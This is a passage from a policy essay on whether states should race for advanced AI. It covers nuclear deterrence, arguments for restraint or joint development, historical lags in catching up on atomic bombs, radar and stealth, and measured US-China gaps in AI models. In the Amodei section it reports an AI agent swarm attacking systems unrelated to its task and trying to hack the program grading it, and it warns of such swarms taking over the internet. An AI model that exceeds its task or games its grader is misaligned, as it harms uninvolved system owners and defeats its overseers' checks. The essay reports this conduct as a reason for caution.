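The best reply is that rivals would still have their nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that even a state with far better AI would need either a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed almost everything, and it could not rehearse either under real conditions. If a strike required a thousand independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, and any failure let some weapons survive, the chance of complete success would be about 37%. The defender could also add decoys, choose its movements at random, smuggle bombs into the attacker's country or move its submarines into lakes. Gubrud himself conceded that nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until the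 new technology was very refined, and that larger, better-hidden arsenals could delay the danger further.

Fearon acknowledges that his reply doesn't rule out a panicked first strike in a crisis. It also applies only to states with secure nuclear forces. If he is right, those forces would keep the peace whether or not the rivals were equal in AI, so a nuclear-armed state that fell well behind in AI would have less to fear than both sides of the debate over AI leads tend to assume.

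## The case for slowing down or building together

The arguments for a long lead and for a balance mostly depend on states staying in control of what they build. Some writers doubt that states could control superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all strategically important tasks. They also think it could shift power too suddenly for a balance to form, so they want rivals to restrain its development or develop it together.

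### Why winning could be a trap

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They accept two assumptions that the case for a race depends on and ask what else would follow from them, without predicting what superintelligence could do.

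One assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to disarm or dominate its rivals. To do so, it would have to improve that state's forces too quickly for rivals to keep up and stop a nuclear power from retaliating. The other assumption is that governments understand this advantage and care above all about survival. A government that didn't understand it would have no reason to race.

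If the United States starts such a project and China's leaders share these assumptions, they would expect to lose their nuclear deterrent for good once it succeeds. That gives them a motive for a preventive attack. They might sabotage American data centres with cyberattacks, or bomb them, and hope that the war stayed limited. Attacking a nuclear power would be very dangerous, but they might prefer that risk to permanent vulnerability.

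Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape this danger:

- **China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do.** But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no need to hurry.
- **The United States hides its progress.** But large data centres, their power use and their suppliers are hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union.
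- **China thinks it may win.** It then has less reason to attack, but only because the race is so close that neither side can spare time for safety.

Spying creates a similar problem. If China can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to use force.

An American project that avoided war would face two other dangers. A system able to defeat every army would also threaten the country that built it if people lost control of it, and the rapid improvement needed for a decisive advantage would leave very little time to develop controls. Even if the controls worked, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. That would make a coup easier, and a coup could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

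The argument works best against people who firmly hold both assumptions. Someone who expects AI to strengthen armies gradually can favour an American lead without wanting a race to superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman accept that distinction. The Chinese government may find it harder to accept, since the same companies and data centres could serve either aim. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive anyway, and both governments believe him, they have less reason to race or to attack.

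### How much trust restraint needs

People who think a race is inevitable often picture it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma instead. Each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only for fear that the other will. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs, shown here for one of the two states:

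| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better when *q* is above 1/9, about 11%. With payoffs like these, Katzke and Futerman can reasonably say that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

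But the result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, the state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would cooperate. If it were 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust would be enough. A government that expects to win safely will assign a high value to racing alone.

In another of their examples, Washington thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It regards both outcomes as equally disastrous, so it builds. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90% sure that China would do the same. If adding the risks of war and domestic takeover raised the total risk of building to 30%, Washington could hold back with 70% confidence. Leaders can therefore choose restraint without perfect trust, but only if they believe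 that winning is dangerous.

### Three risks, and a race that may not have started

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. The danger of losing is easy to overlook. At most one country can win, and an American government that provokes a race has no guarantee of winning it.

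They are less confident than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. A government also seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless. However, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it saw signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

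War could also start by mistake. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side might overestimate its chances of winning. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. A weaker state might automate its nuclear launch decisions to keep up, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

Developers could lose control of AI because alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals they intend, is difficult. Rendall and colleagues argue that building powerful AI is quicker and easier without solving this problem, so a race rewards whoever skips the work. They also warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. For example, if five independent projects each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be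 safe, the chance of at least one making that mistake would be about 41%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but adding competitors raises the overall risk even if each is fairly careful.

Rendall and colleagues don't think China is clearly racing to superintelligence yet. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls so far than in the nuclear arms race, and Beijing's public statements and actions don't obviously suggest that it is trying to get there first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in it. Washington hasn't consistently acted as though it were racing either, since it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China.

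This is decent evidence about China's declared policy, but it can't rule out a secret programme. Chinese companies could also approach superintelligence through ordinary competition, without any order from Beijing. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He reasoned that if he slacked off, other companies would still build the models and end his career. He also distrusted a world in which Anthropic controlled the best AI forever. If Rendall and colleagues are right, American talk of winning could turn this commercial race into a national one.

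### Drexler's case for hedging

In the 1980s, Drexler wanted a democracy to become the "Leading Force" in nanotechnology. In his 2025 essay on AI, *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he advises nearly the opposite, because he thinks no government can be confident of winning.

He gives several reasons. Experts disagree even about what current AI can do. New methods keep reducing the computing power developers need, which makes forecasts based on chips less reliable. AI is speeding up its own development, so sudden jumps are more likely. Governments also don't know what their rivals know. In 2023 Americans discovered that Chinese hackers, in an operation called Volt Typhoon, had been inside critical infrastructure for years. And a better model might not produce a better army, since weapons often perform unexpectedly in war.

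Greater certainty about who will win might be worse, because the loser could feel that its survival was at stake. Drexler suggests that a nuclear state might explode a weapon high above the sea off its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse could destroy electronics in data centres for hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone, and the attacker might gamble that the response would be no more severe than the attack.

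He is more confident about the long run. He expects advanced AI to make it easier to write secure software, check agreements without exposing secrets, and eventually produce defensive weapons in large numbers. Since neither side knows whether it will be ahead by then, each has reason to keep cooperation possible. They could start with safety standards and ways of verifying agreements, without giving up their current military positions.

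Uncertainty can also make a government race harder to guard against the worst case. Drexler's steps are compatible with that, since he allows that states might compete first and cooperate later. His argument therefore supports modest preparations better than it supports slowing down now. These preparations would still be useful, because states that wait for a crisis before working out how to check each other will probably be too late.

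### Amodei's pacing essays

In January 2025, Amodei wanted the United States to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, but in September 2026 he called for AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in the first of his two essays on pacing: AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

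He asked other companies to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. He also asked companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult, and wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

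In the November sequel, Amodei calls for binding law. He proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. To slow self-improvement, he suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build even better ones. Under his proposal, governments could also block the release or training of models that posed an unacceptable risk.

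*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes two smaller steps that Anthropic had meanwhile taken itself. The company delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. This gave it time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment work. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

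Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group considers this a slight underestimate. The effect is small because other research continues while pretraining waits. The two judgments are compatible, because Anthropic could lose its place among American companies in six weeks even if the delay doesn't hold up the whole field for long. The group's figure also doesn't measure what Anthropic gains in security.

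The group expected more from the waiting periods, if companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The estimates for the longer wait are also based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

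### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei still rejects a halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. According to Bauschard, the September essay says they can give up only as much time as they are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Export controls would lengthen the lead and allow more time for safety. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the sequel supports three bills on chip controls.

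A lead over China may not give safety work enough time. If the lead were six months and alignment needed the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, controls or an agreement with China would have to provide another 6 to 18 months. Lifland thinks safety needs many years, more than a lead could provide, so an international agreement is probably essential. The AI Futures Project would have America pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

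Amodei's two aims also conflict. He wants China to cooperate on safety while denying it chips, and China's commerce ministry has already reacted angrily. Simon Goldstein and Salib suggest using the threat of trade restrictions to obtain a deal that slows both countries. Beijing would have more reason to sign this than a deal that leaves it permanently second, although it might see the threat as proof of bad faith. Chinese views vary, though. Zhuang's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026) found that Chinese technology and policy circles were sceptical of a slowdown, much like their American counterparts, but did not reject it outright.

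### Can one side slow down, or both?

Most opponents of a slowdown object that China would gain the lead if only America slowed down, and that if both countries promised to slow down, neither could be sure the other had kept its word. The first objection appears in the headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leavy sides with President Trump, who had declared that whoever wins AI wins.

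Amodei's answer to the first half is for the United States to slow down by no more than its lead over China. This limits the loss only if Washington can measure the lead, and it uses up the advantage that was supposed to deter China. Rendall and colleagues propose a step that would give up less, which is for countries to publish their best alignment methods. Even a country acting alone has reason to do this, because no country benefits if a rival loses control of superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

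On cheating, Katzke and Futerman reply that satellites can see the enormous data centres a superintelligence project would need, and that a state convinced of the dangers wouldn't want to cheat. They also think such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but that seems less likely if superintelligence emerges from ordinary commercial products. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so counting data centres may work only for a while.

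When Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI, it said that the leading laboratories would need to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Embedded evaluators could provide some of that verification, but Beijing would have to trust evaluators inside American companies, and Washington would want equally good access to Chinese companies.

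If one international project did all the most advanced research on superintelligence, as some writers propose, neither country would have to fear that the other would build it first. But governments would still have to make sure that nobody was running a secret project elsewhere and agree on who controlled the shared system. A joint project could also lose control of the system, just as a national one could. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on safety has a better chance, because it could succeed even if the two governments never agreed on anything larger.

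## How long the first state to get a technology has stayed alone

The value of a lead depends on how long it lasts. Since the 1930s, rivals have taken anywhere from a week to more than thirty years to catch up. The range is this wide partly because the gap is measured at different steps in different cases, from the first idea to a weapon in service.

### From a Berlin laboratory to the first tests

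In December 1938 the chemist Otto Hahn discovered in Berlin that a neutron could split a uranium atom, a process called fission. He was worried about the Nazi government but published almost immediately. Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022).

Once physicists knew about fission, they soon thought of using it in a chain reaction, which a bomb needs. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more than one other atom. Only two people, Leo Szilard in Britain and Lev Landau in the Soviet Union, had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years. In early 1939 Enrico Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer and Frédéric Joliot-Curie each saw the possibility independently within about a week. Szilard wanted them all to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. He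 persuaded Fermi, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published in March and April. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a secret project immediately afterwards.

Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan also started research on a bomb, while the German invasion of 1940 ended the French work. The programmes then progressed at different speeds, partly because each made different mistakes. British and German scientists wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. The Americans corrected the British, but nobody corrected the Germans, who had to rely on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Soviet physicists considered only reactors with a uniform mixture of uranium with either graphite or heavy water, which can't run on natural uranium. For two years, the Americans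 overlooked the fact that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, until the British told them.

The programmes differed even more in spending. The United States spent about $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and over $1.8 billion in the next three. At its peak the project employed 125,000 people, and scientific work made up only 8% of the cost. No other country at war could or would spend on that scale. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) concludes that Germany was little nearer a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning.

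The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in August 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. It is surprising that Britain tested three years after the Soviet Union, since British scientists had been ahead of the Americans in theory in 1941 and later worked on the American project. Even after its test, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and didn't produce them in quantity until 1953 (Burr 2009).

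### What Americans expected

American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build a bomb varied widely. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told senators that it would take 20 to 60 years. Time's *World War III Preview* contrasted this with the view of the chemist Irving Langmuir, who had recently visited the Soviet Union and thought three years might be enough. In March 1946 the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe guessed that any of several determined countries could build a bomb in about five years, a forecast that Time's *Striking Twelve* later called remarkably accurate. Another physicist, the Nobel laureate Arthur Compton, was less accurate. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* quotes him in 1948 expecting the Soviet bomb in 1952 at the earliest and saying he wouldn't be surprised if it took until 1970.

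American intelligence estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became less accurate over time. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, reports that in October 1946 analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, but by July 1948 they thought mid-1953 most likely. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 14 months later. Burr found that the analysts repeated the 1953 date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it.

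The analysts had based their estimate of the Soviet schedule on the American project, and they thought a shortage of uranium would slow the Soviets further. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's rich ore and restricted exports of equipment for processing it. But the Soviets were mining poorer ore in the Urals, and an engineer in Soviet-occupied Germany provided a good clue that uranium wasn't scarce. He reported that his factory was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for shipment to the Soviet Union, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for that much pure calcium was making uranium metal, and it was enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts saw the reports but relied on prewar geological surveys instead.

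Groves made a similar mistake. An article in War on the Rocks attributes his estimate to a belief that Soviet industry couldn't give scientists the support they needed. Both forecasts treated the obstacles as fixed, but a government that badly wanted a bomb could overcome many of them by spending heavily.

### The hydrogen bomb: nine months or three years?

In November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device called Mike, with a yield of more than 10 megatons (10 million tons of TNT). The Soviet Union tested what it called a hydrogen bomb in August 1953. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes the CIA's history staff, who wrote that this was "a scant nine months" later. The dates are right, but the two devices worked differently.

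A hydrogen bomb gets part of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atoms, which requires very hot, dense fuel. In Mike, a fission bomb sat at one end of a heavy case, and its radiation compressed a separate capsule of fusion fuel at the other end. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had worked out this two-stage design in 1951. Designers can make the second stage very large because a fission bomb compresses it.

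The Soviet device, nicknamed the Sloika after a layered pastry, had only one stage, in which chemical explosives compressed all the layers of uranium and fusion fuel together. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, explain that such explosives are too weak to compress that much material properly. The Sloika yielded 400 kilotons, less than a twentieth of Mike's yield, and about 80% of that came from fission. Its designers hoped for versions of several megatons, but by mid-1954 they had found it difficult to exceed 0.5 to 1 megaton in a deliverable bomb without using a lot of tritium, an expensive form of hydrogen.

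The Soviet Union tested its first two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955, three years after the American Mike test demonstrated the same capability. The bomb yielded 1.6 megatons even though its designers had deliberately halved its power. An earlier Soviet bomb that used some fusion came nine months after Mike.

The Sloika was still a serious weapon. It weighed about 4.5 tons and an aircraft could carry it, whereas Mike weighed about 80 tons, including refrigeration equipment, and no aircraft could have dropped it. Judged by who first had a usable weapon, the Soviets were arguably ahead for a few months. Mike also got about 80% of its energy from fission, so the fission share can't be used to decide which device was a "true" hydrogen bomb. Some Americans had political reasons to belittle the Sloika, because a Soviet lead would have supported the charge that Oppenheimer and others had held up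 the American programme.

The Sloika probably also helped the Soviets find the better design. A memo from January 1954 shows what looks like a Sloika in a heavy box with an atomic bomb at the other end. Wellerstein and Geist suggest that the designers wanted to compress the Sloika harder than explosives could. The American Bravo test took place that March, after the memo, so it may have sped up the work without supplying the idea. Atomic Archive's *Advancements in Bomb Construction* describes how the test showed the Soviets how far the United States had come.

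### Radar and stealth

Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, compares atomic weapons with radar and stealth aircraft. The physics behind radar had been known since the 1880s, when Heinrich Hertz showed that objects reflect radio waves. In 1904 the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated a device for detecting ships on the Rhine, but hardly anyone was interested. By the 1930s governments feared bombers, and Britain, Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union and several other countries developed radar separately and mostly in secret.

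By 1938 German radar sets were more accurate than British ones. But Britain expected bombers over London, so it linked its radar stations to its fighter squadrons through one command system. German planners were planning for short offensive wars and cared less about defence. Britain's advantage in the summer of 1940 came much more from organisation than from invention. Secrecy also helped. That July the head of German air force intelligence surveyed British air defences without mentioning the radar network.

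Stealth aircraft, which reflect very little radar energy back to the sender, gave the United States a much longer lead. The American F-117 entered service in 1983, about 34 years before China's J-20 in 2017. The Soviet Union had the science first but did not build the aircraft. American engineers used openly available work by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev on how edges scatter radio waves, which the US Air Force had translated by 1971.

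Brow thinks the advantage ended much earlier, in 2002. By then China and Russia were developing layered defences meant to keep American forces at a distance, so they could make stealth less effective without copying it. His date is rough because it is the year an American think tank published its first papers on such defences. Serbia had already shot down an F-117 in 1999, after the aircraft flew the same routes for days. The lead lasted partly because the Soviet Union, the rival most likely to challenge it, collapsed in 1991. After that the United States used stealth mainly against much weaker countries.

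| Capability | First | Later rival | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of a chain reaction, after news of fission | United States and France, early 1939 | Each found it independently | About a week |
| Idea of a plutonium bomb | United States, May 1940 | Germany, July 1940 | 2 months |
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Britain, 1952 | 7 years |
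| Bomb with some fusion, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Radar for detecting aircraft | Britain and Germany, mid-1930s | Each developed it separately | Little or none |
| Radar linked to fighter control | Britain, by 1940 | Germany, later in the war | At least several months |
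| Dreadnought-type battleship in service | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | 3 years |
| Stealth aircraft in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years |
| Stealth aircraft, until defences blunted them | United States, 1983 | China and Russia, about 2002 | 19 years |

### Five channels

Rivals catch up partly through their own work and partly through published science, news that the technology works, espionage, migration, and trade in parts and machines.

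Published science spreads fastest when a finding is simple and many laboratories can repeat it. In 1939, knowledge of fission spread mainly through publication. Physicists read about the discovery, repeated the experiment with equipment they already had, and worked out the consequences themselves. Publication later worked less well because readers didn't always know what to look for. In 1940 Soviet physicists published correct results on graphite in an American journal, and the Germans, who badly needed them, seem not to have noticed. The Soviets overlooked an American paper on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, until their spies reported on plutonium three years later.

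Censorship can also give secrets away. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that left out the most sensitive details. The first version included by mistake a sentence about a problem with reactors, which the editors removed from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and realised that the problem was important.

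Once one state has shown that a technology works, other governments know that money spent on developing it won't be wasted. Before 1945 nobody could be sure of that for the atomic bomb. One published estimate put the uranium-235 needed for a bomb at 44 tons, while two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated "a pound or two". A British report of 1941 put the cost of a plant at $20 million, and the Americans spent over forty times as much. A government that values a bomb at *V* and puts the chance of success at *p* should spend no more than *pV*, so one that had put *p* at 20% can justify spending five times as much when it learns that success is certain. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942, after its spies reported that other countries were working on a bomb, and again right after Hiroshima. But knowing that a technology works may not be enough to copy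 it quickly. The Gulf War of 1991 showed everyone that stealth worked, and China still needed another 26 years to put a stealth fighter into service.

Espionage can supply the missing details, but the scientists who receive them still have to check them and build the technology with their own materials. Soviet spies sent home about 10,000 pages on the atomic bomb. In 1943 they reported that reactors could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium, and in 1945 they described the bomb's design in detail. The first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Ord and Burr both estimate that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two. Without it, then, the test would have come between late 1950 and late 1951. The American forecast of mid-1953 would still have been about two years too late, so espionage explains only part of why the test came earlier than the Americans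 expected.

Espionage mattered much less for the hydrogen bomb. Klaus Fuchs, the most important Soviet spy, had his last contact with the American work in 1946, five years before Teller and Ulam's breakthrough. The Soviet weapons scientist Goncharov acknowledges that espionage helped early Soviet work on fusion but says that Soviet scientists developed many important ideas independently. Wellerstein and Geist find no sign that spies supplied the two-stage design. Even after building their own bomb, Soviet scientists weren't sure that American bombs worked the same way.

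Judging by the spies at Los Alamos, Ord thinks even an equally secure AI laboratory would have its key ideas stolen within about two months to two years. A developer that planned to use its lead to do safety work at the end might then have almost no lead left.

Migration matters because experts carry skills they never write down. Hitler drove many Jewish scientists out of Europe, which weakened the German programme and strengthened its rivals. Frisch and Peierls, whose memorandum started the British effort, were refugees. Ord doubts that the Americans could have finished the plutonium bomb in time without John von Neumann, Teller and George Kistiakowsky, who had all come from Europe. Migration therefore did more to put the United States first than to help anyone catch up. But the Soviets also brought German specialists east after the war, including Nikolaus Riehl, whose team produced uranium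 metal near Moscow. And Fuchs was a German who had joined the British programme and gone with it to Los Alamos.

Trade supplies what a state can't make itself, but much of what the Soviet bomb programme got from abroad was loot or wartime aid. Igor Kurchatov, who led the programme, thought uranium captured in Germany had brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year. The programme's pure calcium came from a German factory under Soviet occupation. The United States sent its wartime ally a kilogram of uranium metal, but made sure it was impure. Ordinary trade has mattered more for China's recent weapons. In *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a witness attributed their improvement mainly to better manufacturing and to foreign parts and technology, some bought and some stolen.

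The effect of these channels is easy to overstate. Montgomery points out that even when states deliberately gave others nuclear weapons technology, the recipients seldom got the bomb sooner. China had planned to use plutonium in its first weapon and switched to enriched uranium because of Soviet help. Without that help, it could probably have tested a plutonium bomb at about the same time.

### Have weapons become harder to copy?

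The lags of the 1940s and 1950s may be a poor guide if modern weapons are harder to copy. In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. They were responding to many scholars' assumption that latecomers catch up cheaply because they can use the leader's research for free.

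A builder has to make thousands of parts work together, and one weak part can ruin the rest. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis say that a 0.1% chance of engine failure would be unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. China had trouble with engines, aerospace software and stealth. Stolen blueprints don't include the experience engineers need to avoid such faults. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

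The table gives Gilli and Gilli some support. They contrast China's struggle to build a stealth fighter with Germany's success in matching the Dreadnought in about three years. But Germany in 1906 was one of the world's strongest industrial powers, while China in 1983 was poor and in no position to build a stealth fighter. A fairer starting point might be 2005, when the F-22, a more comparable American fighter, entered service. That makes China's lag about 12 years, still four times as long as Germany's, though it doesn't show whether the J-20 is as good as the F-22.

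The atomic bomb is harder to explain if complexity protects a lead. Building it required perhaps the largest industrial project ever attempted, yet the Soviet Union caught up in four years. One possible explanation is Waltz's point that missiles don't have to fight other missiles, so a copy of an old bomb is still useful. A fighter does have to beat the enemy's latest weapons, so complexity may protect a lead in aircraft better than a lead in bombs.

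Robert Farley, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), agrees with much of the Gillis' argument but sees limits to it. He notes that missiles are easier to copy than aircraft and that the Gillis say little about the arms trade. He also observes that governments restrict exports because technical difficulty alone doesn't stop technology from spreading, and that a rival that only wants to keep American aircraft away doesn't need equally good aircraft of its own.

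According to Michael Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity, which Brow uses, how soon rivals adopt a weapon depends less on its complexity than on its cost and how much they must reorganise to use it. Rivals usually start to respond after a major public demonstration, and those that can afford the weapon and reorganise for it adopt it first.

This explanation fits the radar case very well. All the radar equipment Britain had installed by the end of 1940 cost about as much as one battleship, so money wasn't the obstacle. Germany had better sets but lacked the organisation. The atomic bomb was extremely expensive, and the Soviet Union was willing to pay while Britain moved more slowly. By the time of the hydrogen bomb, both superpowers already had the laboratories, materials and trained people, which may be why the lag was shorter. Stealth required both money and new ways of fighting. But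 an explanation with two adjustable factors can easily fit four cases, and no one could have used it in 1945 to predict a Soviet bomb in 1949.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, thinks the date of invention matters much less than most people assume. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology (one that many industries can use, such as electricity or computers) is the one that spreads it through its whole economy, which takes decades and many ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and standardised parts across many industries.

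Most of the table can't test Ding's claim, because it lists weapons. The Soviet Union could change the military balance with a small number of bombs, even if its farms and factories never adopted nuclear fission, so the date of the first few bombs mattered a great deal. Radar is closer to the kind of technology Ding means, because Germany had an early device in 1904 and better sets in 1938, yet Britain made better use of the technology in 1940.

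## How far apart the United States and China are in AI

The best Chinese AI models in 2026 were, by most measurements, four to eight months behind the best American ones. By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to match the first atomic bomb. These AI estimates compare released models, so they don't measure how quickly either country puts AI to use in its army or economy. They also depend heavily on who chooses the tests. In spring 2026, one Chinese model was two months behind on its developer's tests and eight months behind on the American government's.

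### Turning scores into months

Testers measure the lag by giving a new Chinese model a set of tasks, finding an earlier American model that did about as well, and counting the time between the two release dates.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured how far GLM-5.2 was behind the leading models at hacking. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One consisted of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst could do to others that need ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so its lag on these tasks was four months.

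The other kind was a long attack on a simulated company network. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the lag is just under seven months. AISI trusts this result less because it has only a few such networks, and because a model may stall because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill. AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

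Subtracting release dates makes a lag look more exact than it is. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score for each model. It gave DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, a score of 144.6, close to that of OpenAI's o4-mini from April, which implies a lag of seven and a half months. But the margin of error ran from about 141 to 147. The lower figure matches an American model from January 2025 and the higher one a model from July, so the true lag could have been about five to ten months.

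### What the measurements found

On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025, so the average mostly describes the years before 2026.

The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a similar gap in spring 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including mathematics, software and hacking. It treated models like students sitting an exam. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

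1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

and a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the resulting scale, 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The earlier American model closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, then about eight months old.

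GLM-5.2 came closer two months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking it matched Opus 4.6, which put it four months behind. British testers independently found the same lag.

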